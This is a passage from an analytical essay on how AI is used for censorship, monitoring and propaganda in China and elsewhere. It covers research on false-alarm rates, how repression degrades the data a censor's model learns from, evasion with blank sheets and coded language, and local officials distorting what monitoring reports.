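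Ryan and colleagues conclude that AI now does much of China's online censorship. Their evidence, which includes product descriptions, procurement documents and job advertisements, shows that companies buy and sell these systems. The evidence doesn't establish what share of deletions AI makes, how often it errs, or whether Eefung's customers really work ten times faster.

Ryan and colleagues also infer from the advertisements that machines still can't match people's political judgement. That may be true, but a platform has other reasons to keep reviewers, such as having someone to blame when a forbidden post gets through. Many advertisements also asked reviewers to report new slang and the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it, which helps reduce the need for reviewers.

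Costs have not fallen in the same way for languages with few speakers. Ryan and colleagues found that most commercial models handle Uyghur, Tibetan and other minority languages too poorly for effective monitoring, because companies have little reason to invest in them. The Chinese government is paying to develop models for this purpose, and companies still advertise for reviewers who read Tibetan and Uyghur. A model good enough to monitor a language could probably also write propaganda in it, so the same investment might ease the shortage of official writers.

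### How better reading changes propaganda

Faster deletion reduces the need for flooding, because removing rival posts raises the official share of attention, as writing more official posts does. Suppose 100 people have seen a rumour and the number doubles every half hour. After two and a half hours, about the time the Zhanggong office took to report its first posts on the Shanshan riots, 3,200 people will have seen it. If a model finds the rumour and the platform deletes it within half an hour, at most 200 will have seen it, and officials may not need to reply.

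Platforms can also use the same scores to decide what to promote. Ryan and colleagues describe recommendation systems that push risky posts down and "positive energy" posts up.

Monitoring might also help officials see which messages are failing. Anthropic banned an account used by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company, to build a surveillance platform. The platform sorted social media users in Iran and the Gulf into groups such as clerical, military and youth. Its Arabic briefings, written in the style of government reports, broke down sentiment by nationality and recommended messages to counter unfavourable views. The user also had Claude write posts for what were probably fake accounts, so the same system would have been used both to monitor opinion and to try to change it.

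That platform was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages on real targets. None of Anthropic's surveillance cases includes a test of whether propaganda worked better after officials revised it in response to monitoring.

### Fear spoils the data

A government that reads every post may still not know what its citizens think, because fear keeps many of them from complaining. In *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, the political scientist Henry Farrell (2023) explains that this is one reason some authoritarian rulers run opinion polls that only officials can read.

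In *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, Yang and Roberts (2023) apply this idea to AI, arguing that censorship and propaganda make a country's text more uniform and that AI developers in repressive states can benefit from the more varied text people write in democracies. Yang tested the argument with 10 million Weibo posts and a model that a Chinese social media company had used to score political sensitivity. According to Farrell, training the censorship system on more censored text barely improved it, while adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter improved it significantly. Yang's later summary, *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control*, reports that accuracy fell as repression increased, especially during political crises.

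This is the best evidence available on whether censorship by AI works, because it measures performance instead of relying on claims by vendors or police units. However, Farrell described the experiment in 2023, and current language models may suffer less from the problem. Many of them have learned from text from around the world, including the kind of writing that helped in Yang's experiment. This foreign text could help a model recognise forbidden opinions, even though it also lets a chatbot leak forbidden facts.

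Chinese rules partly work against this. Ryan and colleagues report that a national standard requires developers of generative AI services to exclude any source of training data in which more than 5% of the material is "illegal or undesirable". A censor could get around the problem by using a foreign model that anyone can download or, as Yang (2024) suggests in *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, by collecting text from abroad. But people abroad don't talk about quite the same things, or in quite the same way, as people inside China would if they could speak freely.

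Even a perfect model can't detect opinions that people don't write down. Suppose that 300 out of 1,000 citizens oppose a policy and 30 of them complain online. The model finds all 30. After a few arrests, only ten people dare to complain, so measured opposition falls by two-thirds although nobody has changed their mind. Self-censorship causes this error more than deletion does, because a platform can keep a copy of what it deletes.

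### False alarms and blank sheets of paper

Censors also have to decide how suspicious a post or person must look before they act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, argue that no improvement in AI can remove this choice. A low threshold catches more opponents but also more innocent people, and a high one misses real threats. The problem is worst when threats are rare. They give the example of a system that is 99% accurate and searches a population in which one person in 10,000 is a real threat. The share of flagged people who are real threats is:

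$$\frac{a\,b}{a\,b + (1-a)(1-b)}$$

Here *a* is the system's accuracy, assumed to be the same for threats and innocent people, and *b* is the share of people who are threats. The same formula applies to posts.

| Share of posts that are really sensitive | Posts flagged per million | Share of flagged posts that are really sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,098 | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 19,800 | 50% |
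| 1 in 10 | 108,000 | 92% |

Censorship can be useful without being perfect, even if a perfect police state is "mathematically out of reach", as Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude. In the first row, reviewers who check only the flagged posts have 99% less to read and still see 99 of the 100 sensitive ones. A second, equally accurate check would reduce the false alarms from 9,999 to about 100 if its mistakes were independent of the first's, though two models might well misread the same irony. A mistaken arrest can also turn a family against the government, which is worse for it than briefly annoying one user with a mistaken deletion. False alarms are therefore a much stronger objection to automated policing than to automated censorship.

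The table also suggests that models work best on subjects where sensitive posts are common, as they might be during a riot. But Yang found that accuracy drops in political crises, so the 99% would probably not hold when the government most needed it.

Part of the reason may be that people change how they write. During the November 2022 protests against lockdowns, demonstrators held up blank sheets of paper, which had no words for a filter to catch. Others use coded language or move to private chats. Censors can learn to recognise a blank sheet or a new code word, but only after enough people have used it for them to notice. Language models should shorten that delay because they can work out unfamiliar wording from context, though none of these studies measures by how much.

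### Who reports the bad news?

Local governments buy much of the monitoring, and the complaints it uncovers are often about them. *Juking the Stats* explains that the same difficulty arises with economic statistics, because leaders use them as a cheap way to monitor lower officials, who then have a reason to alter the numbers. Officials would be just as tempted to alter a monthly score for public satisfaction. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect officials to hide alerts when their superiors want calm and exaggerate them when their superiors want vigilance. Companies that sell the software also have reasons to overstate its accuracy.

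Officials have already misused an automated system in this way. In 2022, people in Henan province wanted to protest after rural banks froze withdrawals in a corruption scandal. Local officials reportedly turned the depositors' COVID-19 health codes red, which prevented them from travelling. The officials had overridden the software, which hadn't misjudged anyone's health, but Anastasopoulos and Lian treat the episode as evidence of the weaknesses of automated control.

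The central government could avoid some of this interference by running its own model directly on posts from the platforms, which would make it less dependent on summaries written by the people it wanted to check. Local officials could still keep bad news from reaching the model by intimidating residents into not posting it.
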